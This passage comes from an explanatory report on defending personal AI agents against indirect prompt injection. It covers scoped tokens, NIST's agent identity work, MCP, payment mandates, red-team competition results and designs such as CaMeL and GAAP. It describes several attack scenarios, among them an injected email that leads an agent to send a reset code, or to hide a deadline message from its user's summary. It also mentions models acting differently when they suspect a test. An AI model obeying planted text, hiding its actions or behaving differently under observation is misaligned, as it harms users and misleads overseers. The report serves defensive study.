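- Expires: in ten minutes.

With a token limited in this way, the mail service would reject any request from the agent to search for the reset code or write to the stranger, even if the planted passage had fooled the model.

RAR provides a format for detailed permissions, but each service has to decide which details it supports and then enforce them. A mail service that doesn't support a permission as specific as "one reply in this thread" can't grant it. In March 2026 the OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains widely used identity standards, told NIST that detailed access management is "still maturing in its use and deployment". It described a mismatch between what people and agents expect from this infrastructure and what organisations have built.

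If the model writes the request after reading the stranger's email, the planted passage can influence the permissions as well. The software should therefore set the permissions before the model reads the email, using the user's instruction and her address book. This would also defeat a forged message claiming that the friend has a new email address, because the permitted address wouldn't come from the message.

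Open-ended requests are the hardest to translate into narrow permissions. "Answer my friend about Saturday" is easy, but with "deal with my inbox while I'm away", nobody knows in advance which messages will need an answer. The agent would have to ask for either a broad permission or a long series of small ones. A user who has to approve each small request may soon stop reading them, a problem usually called approval fatigue.

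When one agent delegates work to another, such as a travel program asking a booking program for help, it should pass on less authority than it has. NIST mentions a specification called Transaction Tokens, which would carry the original permission from agent to agent and let each one narrow it. This would stop the booking program from acquiring the user's full access, but if the travel program has already been hijacked, the booking program will receive valid permission for a task the user didn't request.

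### NIST's identity project

NIST is working on these questions at its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems from commercial products and writes guides to them. The project began with a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), open for comment from 5 February to 2 April.

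The paper raises most of the right questions, including how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict an agent's actions, how an agent might convey the purpose of its actions, and whether a user who may see several pieces of data separately should also see what an agent produces by combining them. A separate heading covers how to prevent prompt injection and how to limit the damage afterwards. The paper also proposes tracking where an agent's prompts and data came from, which is more relevant to the dinner message than any of the login standards it lists. A system with such records could treat a request to send mail differently once the model had read something from a stranger.

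However, Booth and colleagues chose to start with companies, which can see and control their agents. Later versions of the project may cover agents for individuals. The paper also excludes systems that only retrieve documents and answer questions, as did NIST's January request for information.

Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that, according to Ryan Galluzzo of NIST, the NCCoE received around 650 emails in response, most with dozens of pages attached. More commenters preferred extending existing identity standards to cover agents than creating new ones. The centre then decided early on to include consumer uses as well.

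The August blog post explains why consumers are harder to protect. A company can register its employees' agents and give them credentials. A shop or mail service has little control over the agent a customer uses and may not even recognise it as an agent, especially if the customer has shared her password with it. NIST concludes that the secure way to connect an agent also has to be easy, or people will keep sharing passwords. This seems right, and it puts most of the responsibility on suppliers and online services, since they decide how easy each method is.

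On 27 October NIST published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), which sets out ten principles for agent identity systems in both company and consumer use. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises them as a group, and most of that summary is somewhat relevant to injection.

| What the tenets call for | Effect on the dinner message |
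|---|---|
| The agent has its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it | The log shows that the agent sent the code, and for whom |
| Access is minimal, temporary and revocable | Stops the theft if "minimal" means one thread, but not if it means the whole mailbox |
| People take part when the stakes rise | She may notice the stranger's address, if the system counts an email as high stakes |
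| What the agent may do is separate from what it decides to try | The planted passage can't widen the agent's permissions |
| The agent can't alter the record of its actions | The stranger can't have the agent delete the evidence |

NIST holds that "guardrails alone are insufficient", where guardrails are protections that rely on the model's behaviour. According to Biometric Update, addressing a confused deputy under the tenets requires a combination of delegation, least privilege, separate policies and deterministic access decisions. A deterministic decision is always the same for the same request, whatever the model has read, so software outside the model would have to make it.

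The tenets, at least as Biometric Update summarises them, address a slightly different attack from the one in the dinner example. Its report describes prompt injection as untrusted input that tricks an agent into expanding its own reach. In the dinner example, the agent could already read every message and write to anybody, and the stranger's email only changes whom the agent writes to. A system could satisfy a loose reading of all the tenets and still forward the code, so protection depends heavily on how narrowly the supplier defines minimal access.

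NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every tenet. It plans demonstrations in company and consumer settings, followed by a practice guide with working examples. NCCoE's *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* says the project is still soliciting comments, now on a rolling basis instead of within a fixed period. FedScoop reports that the first publicly described demonstration concerns software development. An example built around a consumer's private mailbox is probably some time away.

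### What MCP requires, and what it leaves to the application

A growing number of agents access mail and other services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). An MCP server is a program that offers tools, such as "search mail", and an MCP client is the part of the agent that calls them. Booth and colleagues describe OAuth as MCP's primary method for authorising agents.

The November 2025 version of the specification set detailed rules for servers reached over the internet. A client had to name the server it wanted a token for, and the server had to reject any token not issued for it. A server also was not allowed to pass the client's token to another service, so it needed a separate token to call Gmail, for instance. These rules prevent a malicious or careless server from reusing a token in places the user never intended.

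There were two large exceptions. Authorisation was optional, so a server could offer its tools without it. The OAuth rules also didn't apply to servers running on the user's own computer, which were supposed to take their credentials from their local environment. For a program like OpenClaw, that may mean a configuration file.

MCP's security advice also discusses confused deputies, but it uses the term for a narrower attack. Some MCP servers connect their clients to another service and use a single registered identity there for all clients. If the user has approved that identity once, the other service may skip its consent screen the next time. An attacker can then send her a prepared link that makes the service issue an authorisation code, which ends up with him. The remedy is for the server to get the user's consent separately for each client. This stops a stranger from obtaining his own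 access, but the stranger in the dinner example doesn't need any because he gets the user's agent to act for him.

If her agent used MCP, its client would present a token issued for the mail server, and the server would accept it and return the search results. The planted passage would come back as ordinary tool output. The application determines how the model handles that output, which later calls are allowed, and whether the user is asked first. The specification recommended that a person should always be able to refuse a tool call, but its developers acknowledged that the protocol can't enforce its own security principles.

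The protocol also can't stop a user from combining compliant servers into the lethal trifecta, because each server has access only to the requests it receives.

A dishonest MCP server can ask users for secrets through a procedure called elicitation. Elicitation lets a server request more information from the user in the middle of a task, such as which of two dates she prefers, and the same form could ask for her password. NIST notes that the protocol specifically warns against using elicitation for sensitive information, but a dishonest developer will ignore the warning. Auth0 recommends that users never grant permissions inside the agent's chat window, and instead see a separate consent screen that the model didn't write. That would help here too, because a user who is used to a separate screen has some reason to be suspicious of a password request in the chat.

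### Signed mandates for payments

Payments are the area where standards come closest to recording what the user actually wanted. Google launched the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 with a large group of payment and technology companies. Its main idea is the mandate, a digital document that describes a purchase and carries a cryptographic signature. If anyone changes the document afterwards, the signature no longer matches. At its launch AP2 had three kinds:

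- A cart mandate lists the exact items, the price and the shop. The user signs it when she is present to approve the purchase.
- An intent mandate sets conditions for a purchase that the agent may make later without her, such as a type of product and a maximum price.
- A payment mandate tells the bank and the card network that an agent was involved and whether the user was present.

Suppose the user accepts the dinner invitation and asks her agent to order a bottle of wine to take along. The agent finds one for £15, and she signs a cart mandate for it. A hijacked agent can't turn the order into ten bottles or send the money to another shop, because the changed order wouldn't match the cart she signed. In a dispute, the shop and the bank can both check what she agreed to. An OAuth scope for "make purchases" would neither prevent those changes nor show which purchase she had approved.

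A signed mandate gives the user weaker protection against manipulation that happens before she signs. A seller could hide text in a product description that makes the agent recommend his overpriced wine. The user would see the bottle and the price, find nothing obviously wrong and sign. The mandate would be genuine proof that she agreed to the purchase, even though the seller had manipulated the choice.

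With an intent mandate, she doesn't see the bottle before the agent buys it. If she has signed for "red wine, up to £25, delivered by Saturday", a £24 bottle of very bad wine from the manipulative seller satisfies every condition. She could add more conditions, such as a list of shops, but each one makes the agent more likely to find nothing suitable. The mandate caps her loss at £25, and many people might accept that risk for small purchases.

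*Whispers of Wealth* (2026) describes attacks on a working AP2 shopping agent built with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model. In one attack, injected text changed how the agent ranked products. Another got the agent to disclose sensitive user data. Simple prompts were enough, and neither attack required forging a signature. The model was already old by the end of 2026, so newer ones may well be harder to attack this way. But the gap in the protocol doesn't depend on the model, because a signature protects the contents of a mandate but doesn't affect how the agent arrived at them.

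Mandates also protect only purchases that use them. A shop that required a cart mandate signed by the customer would have blocked the fake "Read More" order in the test by Choi and colleagues, but a shop that accepts one click and a saved card wouldn't have. Similarly, if the account that the stranger takes over with the reset code has a saved card, he can buy things without an agent or a mandate.

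The FIDO Alliance is the industry body behind passkeys, which replace passwords with cryptographic keys on users' devices. It and other standards bodies are looking at ways to give agents their own authenticators, tied to the identity of a user, but NIST described this work in August 2026 as still in its early phases. If it succeeds, a shop will be able to tell an agent from a person and see whose agent it is, but it still won't know whether the person wanted a particular purchase.

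Biometric Update reports that Dominic Forrest, chief technology officer of the identity company iProov, made this point at FIDO's own conference, Authenticate 2026. He said an agent may show that it authenticated with a valid passkey although nobody has verified its specific intent, and that a service that receives only a passkey or a password can't distinguish the human's authorisation from the agent's. iProov, which sells face verification and so has an interest in this solution, has released open-source software that requires proof the agent can't supply, such as the user's live face. This would stop an agent from approving its own purchase, but the user could still approve a bad one, and few people would want a face check for every email.

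The payments lawyer Judie Rinearson told the same conference that legal protection for people whose agents make fraudulent purchases currently comes from credit card regulations. She welcomed the industry's work on protocols for evidence but thought that lasting trust would also require regulation. Card rules may get the user her money back for the wine, but they don't help with a leaked reset code or private email, because a bank cannot undo a disclosure.

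## How well do trained models and filters resist injected instructions?

By late 2026, the most resistant models ignored nearly every injected instruction when testers tried each one only once. Testers who could keep trying, or who had time to study one model closely, still succeeded some of the time. Their success rate varies so much with the test that the published percentages are hard to use when choosing an agent.

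### Training, marking and screening

Suppliers train their models to rank instructions by source, which OpenAI calls the instruction hierarchy. The supplier's own rules come first and the user's requests next, while text that a tool returns, such as an email, should have no authority. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on the model behind its personal agent Dots, describes the training. An automated attacker called GPT-Red writes malicious instructions, and OpenAI trains the model to resist them while still finishing the legitimate task, because an agent that avoided attacks by ignoring everything in the inbox would be useless.

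Developers can also mark untrusted text, as OpenClaw does. Microsoft calls its version spotlighting. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, Microsoft combines it with hardened system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model) and a detection tool called Prompt Shields.

A classifier is a separate model that sorts text into categories, here hostile and harmless. It can screen an email before the main model processes it, or check an action before the software carries it out. Checking the action would probably work better against the dinner message. The stranger's passage reads like a routine request, but sending a reset code to an unknown address has little to do with answering a friend about Saturday.

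Several consumer products depend on these methods. Anthropic uses classifiers in Claude in Chrome, and Google lists adversarial training and model hardening among its defences for Gemini in its Workspace office software and the consumer app. Google DeepMind (2025) recommends layers of protection, with input and output checks catching some of what the model misses and ordinary software restricting the rest.

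A classifier is also a model processing text that an attacker wrote, so it can make mistakes too, as Microsoft's did with EchoLeak. Making it stricter means it blocks more genuine mail. If a filter wrongly blocks 1% of genuine messages, a user who gets 100 a day loses about one a day. Google says indirect injection is "not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on".

### Why old attacks make a poor test

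The standard example is an experiment in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published in January 2025. CAISI staff used AgentDojo, the same benchmark Choi and colleagues used, to test an agent running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then among the models most resistant to hijacking.

In AgentDojo's simulated workspace, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI's staff and specialists from the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for the same model, and the best of these succeeded 81% of the time. They developed the attacks on one set of user tasks and measured them on another, so that the attacks could not be tailored to the test tasks. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's banking, travel and chat environments, so a real attacker may not need to know much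 about the victim's set-up.

CAISI also tested five harmful tasks separately. One of them, sending a two-factor authentication code to an outsider, closely resembles the dinner message. The average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt at each task to 80% with 25 attempts. But some tasks succeeded far more often than others, and the average weighted a harmless email to a stranger and stealing files for ransom equally. CAISI therefore recommends reporting each task separately.

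Claude 3.5 Sonnet is long out of date, so its scores are weak evidence about current products. But the experiment is still a good reason to doubt any test that uses only known attacks.

Nasr and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in published research. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, they attacked 12 defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by the user to make a model break its content rules). The reported attack success rates for most of these defences were close to zero, but the researchers got past the defences by adapting their attacks to each one.

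They also held a contest in which people attacked ten models and five defences using tasks from AgentDojo. An attack counted only if the agent completed both the user's task and the attacker's. This condition was stricter than the one for the automated attacks. It was also realistic, because a user who gets what she asked for has little reason to check what else the agent did.

Defences that stop copied attacks are still useful against criminals who don't devise their own, and most of the injections Google found on the public web were crude. But a supplier's report of a 0% attack success rate means little unless the testers knew about the defence and tried to get around it.

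### The public competition

The security company Gray Swan organised a much larger test with the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and several AI developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people competed for prizes totalling $40,000. They made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 (about 3.2%) succeeded. Every model was vulnerable to at least one attack, as CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* emphasises.

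The competition had 41 scenarios, in which agents used tools, wrote software or operated a computer through its screen. To succeed in most of them, an attacker had to get the agent to take a harmful action and conceal it in its final answer. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to check her urgent mail. A fake marketing email contains instructions to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If the agent complied, the user would see an ordinary summary and miss her deadline. The agent could do this without permission to send anything.

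Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%) and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%). They succeeded more often against agents that called tools (4.8%), the group a personal mail agent belongs to, than against agents that operated a computer (3.1%) or wrote software (2.5%).

More capable models were not reliably safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 scored similarly on a hard science test, but attacks succeeded nearly twice as often against Gemini. Dziemian and colleagues think a model's family and training matter more than its general ability.

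After the competition, 2,679 of the successful attacks were tried on all the models. The 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the others. Attacks that had beaten the weak Qwen3 VL model never worked on Opus 4.5. A criminal who beats the most resistant model could therefore use the same attacks on most of the others. One template, with small changes of wording, worked on nine models and in 21 scenarios.

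Unlike the stranger in the dinner example, the contestants could see the agent's conversation with its user and knew which action to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. But they didn't test attacks that develop over several turns, and they switched off step-by-step reasoning in most of the models. Reasoning may help a little, since attacks in the later test worked on Kimi K2 30% of the time with reasoning and 35% without it.

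All 13 models are now old. Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times in 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), and has started a three-week bug bounty against agents in their production software. The bounty should be more informative for consumers, because they use a whole product, not a bare model.

### What developers report about newer models

In OpenAI's internal test, which uses GPT-Red as the attacker, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections, up from 96.23%. Successful attacks fell from about one in 27 attempts to about one in 480. OpenAI also dropped two older injection tests because recent models had nearly perfect scores on them. But GPT-Red also helped to train GPT-6 Astra, and a model tends to do best against the attacker it was trained against.

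In another of OpenAI's tests, an agent found a message board full of instructions to disclose private information and do other improper things. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, followed them 52% of the time. Astra read the board in some runs but never followed the instructions.

Astra did less well against attacks from outside the company. Gray Swan tested a version of Astra with safeguards on 1,810 attacks collected from its competitions. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed, averaged over the scenarios, was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

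Anthropic reports a wider range of tests, some with attackers that adapt. In late 2025 it gave an automated attacker 100 attempts in each of its browser test environments. On Claude Opus 4.5 without safeguards, 8.0% of the attacks succeeded. The safeguards from the first preview of Claude in Chrome reduced this only to 7.6%, while the improved ones reduced it to 1.4%. So filters can help a lot, but a buyer learns very little from knowing only that a product has one.

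The results also depend on what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 injection attempts in a restricted programming environment. When it operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The rate of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, in 129 browser scenarios. This is impressive given that, according to VentureBeat, an adaptive attacker succeeded in 31.5% of attempts against Opus 4.8 across 129 browser environments before its safeguards engaged. The two set-ups may differ, so the model itself may not account for the whole improvement. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of what users encounter, attacks could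 still succeed in up to about 2.3% of such scenarios, at the 95% confidence level.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the model did at least as well as Opus 5 on every injection test, but also that it is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's statement that it saw regressions in jailbreak resistance in its November models. Jailbreaks are a different attack, but these regressions are a reason not to assume that an injection score from September still holds after an update.

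Google has published less. VentureBeat found that Google claimed stronger resistance to prompt injection in its Gemini 3 launch materials but gave no number. Gray Swan's public Frontier Hazard Tracker provides some figures for newer models. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best on the tracker's injection test, with attack success rates of 2.3% and 2.5% across 15 attacks. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had been the weakest model in the 2025 competition, so a developer can evidently improve a lot in about a year.

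The tracker also shows very high rates for some open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives the rate for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. In *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, the security writer Schneier (2026) quotes Anthropic's results for its own and other companies' models.

| Model | Attack success within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's tests | Who published the figure |
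|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | Anthropic |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2.3% | Gray Swan |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% | OpenAI |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 64.7% | Gray Swan |
| Nvidia Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 94.3% | Gray Swan |

Someone who runs OpenClaw on a model at the bottom of the table is probably taking a much greater risk than someone who uses one at the top. Small differences mean very little, because OpenAI and Anthropic report different scores for the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's figure comes from attacks collected in the first quarter and April of 2026. Anthropic may have used a different selection of attacks or run the model with different settings.

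### Why the figures are hard to compare

Several groups tested Claude Opus 4.5 at about the same time, which makes it a good example. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports another Gray Swan test and is the source of the figures for 1 and 100 strong attacks.

| What testers measured on Claude Opus 4.5 | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of all attempts in the public competition that succeeded | 0.5% |
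| Share of competition scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded | 35.1% |
| Share of attacks collected from the competition that worked when repeated on it | 2.5% |
| Chance that one "very strong" attack succeeds | 4.7% |
| Chance of at least one success in 100 such attempts | 63% |
| Share of adaptive browser attacks that succeeded without safeguards | 8.0% |
| Share of adaptive browser attacks that succeeded with improved safeguards | 1.4% |

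Both the 0.5% and the 63% are accurate, so a supplier could advertise the first while a competitor quoted the second. The 0.5% includes every failed idea that a contestant tried, so it depends partly on how good the contestants' ideas were. The 35.1% is more useful for judging whether a determined person could find a way in.

Readers can also mistake whether a higher score is better or worse. VentureBeat contrasts Anthropic's 31.5% for Opus 4.8 with an OpenAI score of 0.963. Anthropic's figure is the share of an adaptive attacker's attempts that succeeded. OpenAI's figure, where higher is better, measures resistance to known attacks on a single part of a product. The difference between the two numbers is therefore meaningless.

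Developers may also have seen the attacks before. Gray Swan gives each participating company the attacks that worked on its models, so the company can improve those models. This is a sensible way to make agents safer, but models trained on those attacks will do better on a benchmark that contains them, and their resistance to new attacks may have improved less.

A model may also behave differently if it suspects it is being tested. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic's November models expressed this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude models. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. If a model were unusually careful during an injection test, its score would overstate how well it resists injections in real use.

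Nearly all these tests also concern planted instructions, so their results don't apply to the forged data that Choi and colleagues tested.

### From one message to a full inbox

A low success rate for one message can still produce a high risk over many. If each hostile item has probability p of succeeding, and the items are independent, the chance of at least one success among n items is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

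For p = 1% and n = 100, this gives the 63% mentioned earlier. If the supplier improves its model until p is 0.1%, the chance falls to 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. But an attacker who can send 1,000 messages instead of 100 again has a 63% chance.

Treating attempts as independent can overstate how often repeated attacks succeed, as the results for Opus 4.5 show. One strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be about 38% in ten attempts and about 99% in 100. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%, so the assumption is fairly accurate for ten attempts but badly off for 100.

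The main reason is probably that a success rate averages very different cases. A rate of 1% could mean that every message has a 1% chance of working, or that one message in 100 always works and the other 99 never do. In the second case, an attacker gains nothing by resending a failed message but can reuse one that works as often as he likes. Real attacks seem to lie somewhere in between. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated attacks that had already beaten a Claude or GPT model, at least half worked on the same model again, a far higher rate than the average for new attempts.

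An attacker who learns from each failure can succeed more often than the formula implies. The 63% is also not a forecast of any household's risk, because nobody knows how many hostile messages an ordinary user's agent will process.

For the supplier, the expected number of successful attacks across all users may matter most. If a criminal sends one message to a million people who use the same agent, and the success rate is 0.1%, an average of 1,000 agents will do what he wants. This average holds even if the attempts aren't independent, but the actual total could then vary much more. Because all the agents run the same model, most such messages might fail on nearly every agent, while an occasional one works on a large share of them.

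### What a pass mark would have to specify

A standard for personal agents would have to define what the attack success rate measures before setting a maximum. For a mail agent, one useful measure would be the chance that an attacker steals a password reset code from the inbox within 100 messages. The standard would need separate limits for different harms, because a stolen code is much worse than an unwanted calendar entry.

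It would also have to describe the attacker. A stranger who sends an email usually can't see how the victim's agent responds, but he can sign up for the same product and practise on his own account. Testers should be able to practise this way too, with a fixed amount of time and money, and they should know which defences the product uses.

The attacks would have to be new to the supplier. A standards body could keep a set of attacks secret, use it once and then replace it. Each year's set might be harder or easier than the last, so the testers would also need to run some older models on it to keep the scores comparable.

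Buyers need test results for the product with its default settings, including any filters. Testing the model alone as well would show how much the product's result depends on those filters. Updating the model or the filters could change the result, so the standard would have to specify which changes require a new test. It would also have to set a minimum score on ordinary tasks, because an agent can avoid injections by refusing to read mail.

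Somebody would then have to choose the maximum success rate for attacks. A limit of 0.1% per message would still allow about 1,000 successful attacks for every million hostile messages that agents process. Testers can estimate the success rate, but whether it is acceptable depends on what the agent can do with the account.

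## Can software outside the model enforce limits on it?

Software outside the model can enforce limits that stop some attacks. The model proposes an action, such as sending an email, and ordinary software checks it against rules before carrying it out. In the dinner example, this can stop the theft of the reset code even when the model follows the planted text. But agents built this way finish fewer tasks, and somebody has to write rules that fit what the user wants.

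Software outside the model already enforces some of the protections described earlier. Claude's tool for fetching web pages, for example, restricts which addresses it will open, regardless of the model's output. Researchers have since tried to apply the same principle to everything an agent does.

### How CaMeL works

The best-known design is CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning". Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published it in March 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. It builds on a proposal that Simon Willison made in 2023 to divide an agent between two models, one that can use tools and one that reads untrusted text. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how the newer system handles a request:

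1. A "privileged" model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of the language Python. It never sees emails, web pages or anything else that the tools return.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line and makes the tool calls.
3. When a step requires somebody to understand a text, the interpreter gives the text to a "quarantined" model. This model has no tools and can only return a value, such as a date or an email address.
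4. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with the people who may read it. A value computed from others inherits their labels.
5. Before each tool call, a policy (a small piece of code) looks at the call and the labels on its inputs, then allows or refuses it.

Willison's original proposal had only the two models, and Debenedetti and colleagues found a weakness in it. Suppose the user asks the agent to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. An attacker who can edit the notes can't add a step to the program, but can get the quarantined model to return the attacker's address as Bob's. The program then sends the document to the attacker. The labels and policies are meant to prevent this.

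### The dinner message under CaMeL

When the user asks her agent to answer her friend about Saturday, the privileged model might write a program with these steps:

1. Get the friend's address from the address book.
2. Search recent mail about Saturday.
3. Have the quarantined model extract the day and time of the friend's invitation.
4. Check the calendar for that time.
5. Send an acceptance to the address from step 1 if she is free, and an apology if she isn't.

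Step 2 retrieves the stranger's email, and the quarantined model reads it in step 3. The planted passage may well fool that model, but the model can return only a day and a time. The program has no step that searches for a reset code or messages anyone except the friend, so the theft fails.

A less carefully written program might take the friend's address from the mail. The stranger could then substitute his own, but that address would carry a label showing that it came from an untrusted message. Under a sensible policy for sending mail, the system would refuse to use the address or ask the user first.

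CaMeL guarantees that text arriving after planning can't add a tool call to the program, and that every call that runs has passed its policy. Both guarantees depend on a trustworthy user request, correct labels and policies, and an interpreter without bugs. A user who pastes a stranger's text into her request loses the protection.

CaMeL does not guarantee that the extracted values are true. The stranger could still make the quarantined model return the wrong time, causing the agent to decline an invitation the user wanted to accept. That would be much less serious than a stolen account.

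### Labels and permitted destinations

The labelling in CaMeL is a form of information-flow control, a technique that computer scientists developed in the 1970s. It asks whether an untrusted source could have influenced a value, and who may receive that value. A household's rules might look like this:

| Data | May it determine who gets a message? | Who may receive it |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own request | Yes | The user and people she names |
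| The friend's entry in her address book | Yes | The user and the friend |
| The friend's message | No | The user and the friend |
| The shop's reset code | No | The user |
| The stranger's message | No | The user and the stranger |

When software combines two values x and y into a new value z, only people who may read both may read the result:

readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

The user and the friend may both read the friend's words, but only the user may read the reset code, so only the user may read a reply that contains both. The software would refuse to send that reply to the friend or to the stranger. Trust works the same way, so a value is only as trustworthy as the least trustworthy data used to produce it.

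These rules make labels stricter as a task goes on. An agent that summarizes a whole inbox can produce a summary it is not allowed to send to anyone. Practical systems therefore need exceptions, and each exception is a possible way around the rules.

CaMeL checks a call only when it is about to run, so a program may fail halfway through. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a check of the whole program beforehand. In its example, a program reads messages in a chat channel, has the quarantined model find Bob's email address in them, and sends an email to that address. The software can determine from the program alone that an untrusted value will set the recipient, so it rejects the program before any tool runs and sends the privileged model a description of what to repair. Because the software has to account for every path the program might take, it also blocks some safe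 programs.

### Gaps in the guarantee

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports mistakes in how CaMeL's interpreter tracks labels. One involves steps that don't run. Suppose a program sets a note, labelled public, to "rich" and changes it to "poor" if the user's bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the note stays "rich" and keeps its public label, so the agent may send it to anyone even though it reveals something about the balance.

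CaMeL also lets the privileged model try again after a program fails. The retry loop runs outside the interpreter, where nothing tracks labels. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can depend on a secret, so repeated attempts could leak the secret one bit at a time. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents, acknowledges that its version inherits the first of these problems.

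The stranger in the dinner example would struggle to exploit these gaps because he doesn't write the program. The gaps matter more for the claim that CaMeL offers a guarantee, since that guarantee depends on the tracking.

Garby and colleagues built a small programming language for agents and proved that it has a property called noninterference. Roughly, if two runs differ only in secret data, an outsider who sees only the public results can't tell them apart, except perhaps by whether a run finishes. A proof-checking program verified the proof, which still relies on somebody labelling the data sources correctly. A second proof shows that secrets stay protected even if a program treats some untrusted data as trustworthy, but the guarantee against manipulation by that data is then weaker.

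### Security and lost usefulness

Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, compared with 84% for an agent without defences. Later tests by other groups confirmed CaMeL's security but found a much larger loss of usefulness.

Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with GPT-5.2. It completed 66.7% of ordinary tasks with its policies off and 37.5% with them on. With the policies on, it resisted every attack in the 231 attacked runs that finished. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) reports a similar result across all of AgentDojo, where none of 629 attacks succeeded but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. The strict version that Choi and colleagues tested did little better.

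Part of the difference probably arises because a benchmark with no user to ask counts a task as failed when the software refuses an action. In a real product, the software could ask the user about an unknown recipient and continue if she agreed. The banking test is also small, with 16 tasks run three times each, so its percentages are rough.

Garby and colleagues sorted the same test's 144 combinations of task and attack by whether the user's task gave the attacker anything to work with. In 97 of them, planning first was enough to stop the attack, because it needed a tool call that would never appear in a program for that task. For example, an attempt to steal money while the agent summarises old transactions fails without any labels. Only the other 47 combinations tested the policies.

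One exception was a task that told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. With the policies off, CaMeL wrote a program that could carry out almost any instruction in the file, which gave an attacker control again. Users do make such requests. A busy parent might reasonably ask an agent to do whatever the school's email says.

Garby and colleagues' own agent completed 75% of the banking tasks with GPT-5.2, with its rules always switched on. It achieved this partly by letting the planning model declare, before seeing any outside data, that the program could trust certain values it would otherwise treat as untrusted. Across three models, two of 1,296 attempted attacks succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to pay a bill as described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file. Labels cannot distinguish a false bill from a real one when both arrive the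 same way.

### GAAP asks the user where her data may go

CaMeL's policies come from a developer. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026) presents GAAP, a system that builds its policies from the user's decisions instead. GAAP allows the agent to disclose a piece of private data to a recipient only if the user has agreed to share that data with that recipient.

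GAAP assumes an attacker who can see everything the model receives, determine everything it produces, and control some or all of the outside services. It also treats the company that supplies the model as an outsider. GAAP guarantees that the attacker learns no private data except what the user has allowed the attacker, or a service the attacker controls, to receive. This guarantee holds whatever the model does, provided the software that checks the rules is sound.

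In GAAP, the model writes a plan in a simple, purpose-built language. An interpreter runs the plan and tracks each piece of private data through the steps. Before the plan sends data to anyone, the interpreter checks for a matching permission. If there is none, it stops and asks the user, then stores the answer for next time.

In the dinner example, the model might follow the instructions in the stranger's passage, find the reset code and propose to send it. GAAP would pause and ask the user whether the contents of the shop's email may go to an address she has never seen. Its guarantee would hold even if she said yes, because it covers only whether GAAP follows her permissions, not how well people answer such questions.

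GAAP also logs what it has disclosed. Suppose the agent gives an airline the user's passport number at check-in, and she later asks it to email the booking confirmation to a friend. The confirmation may contain the passport number. Because the log records that the airline has the number, GAAP prompts her about the passport number too, which she might otherwise overlook.

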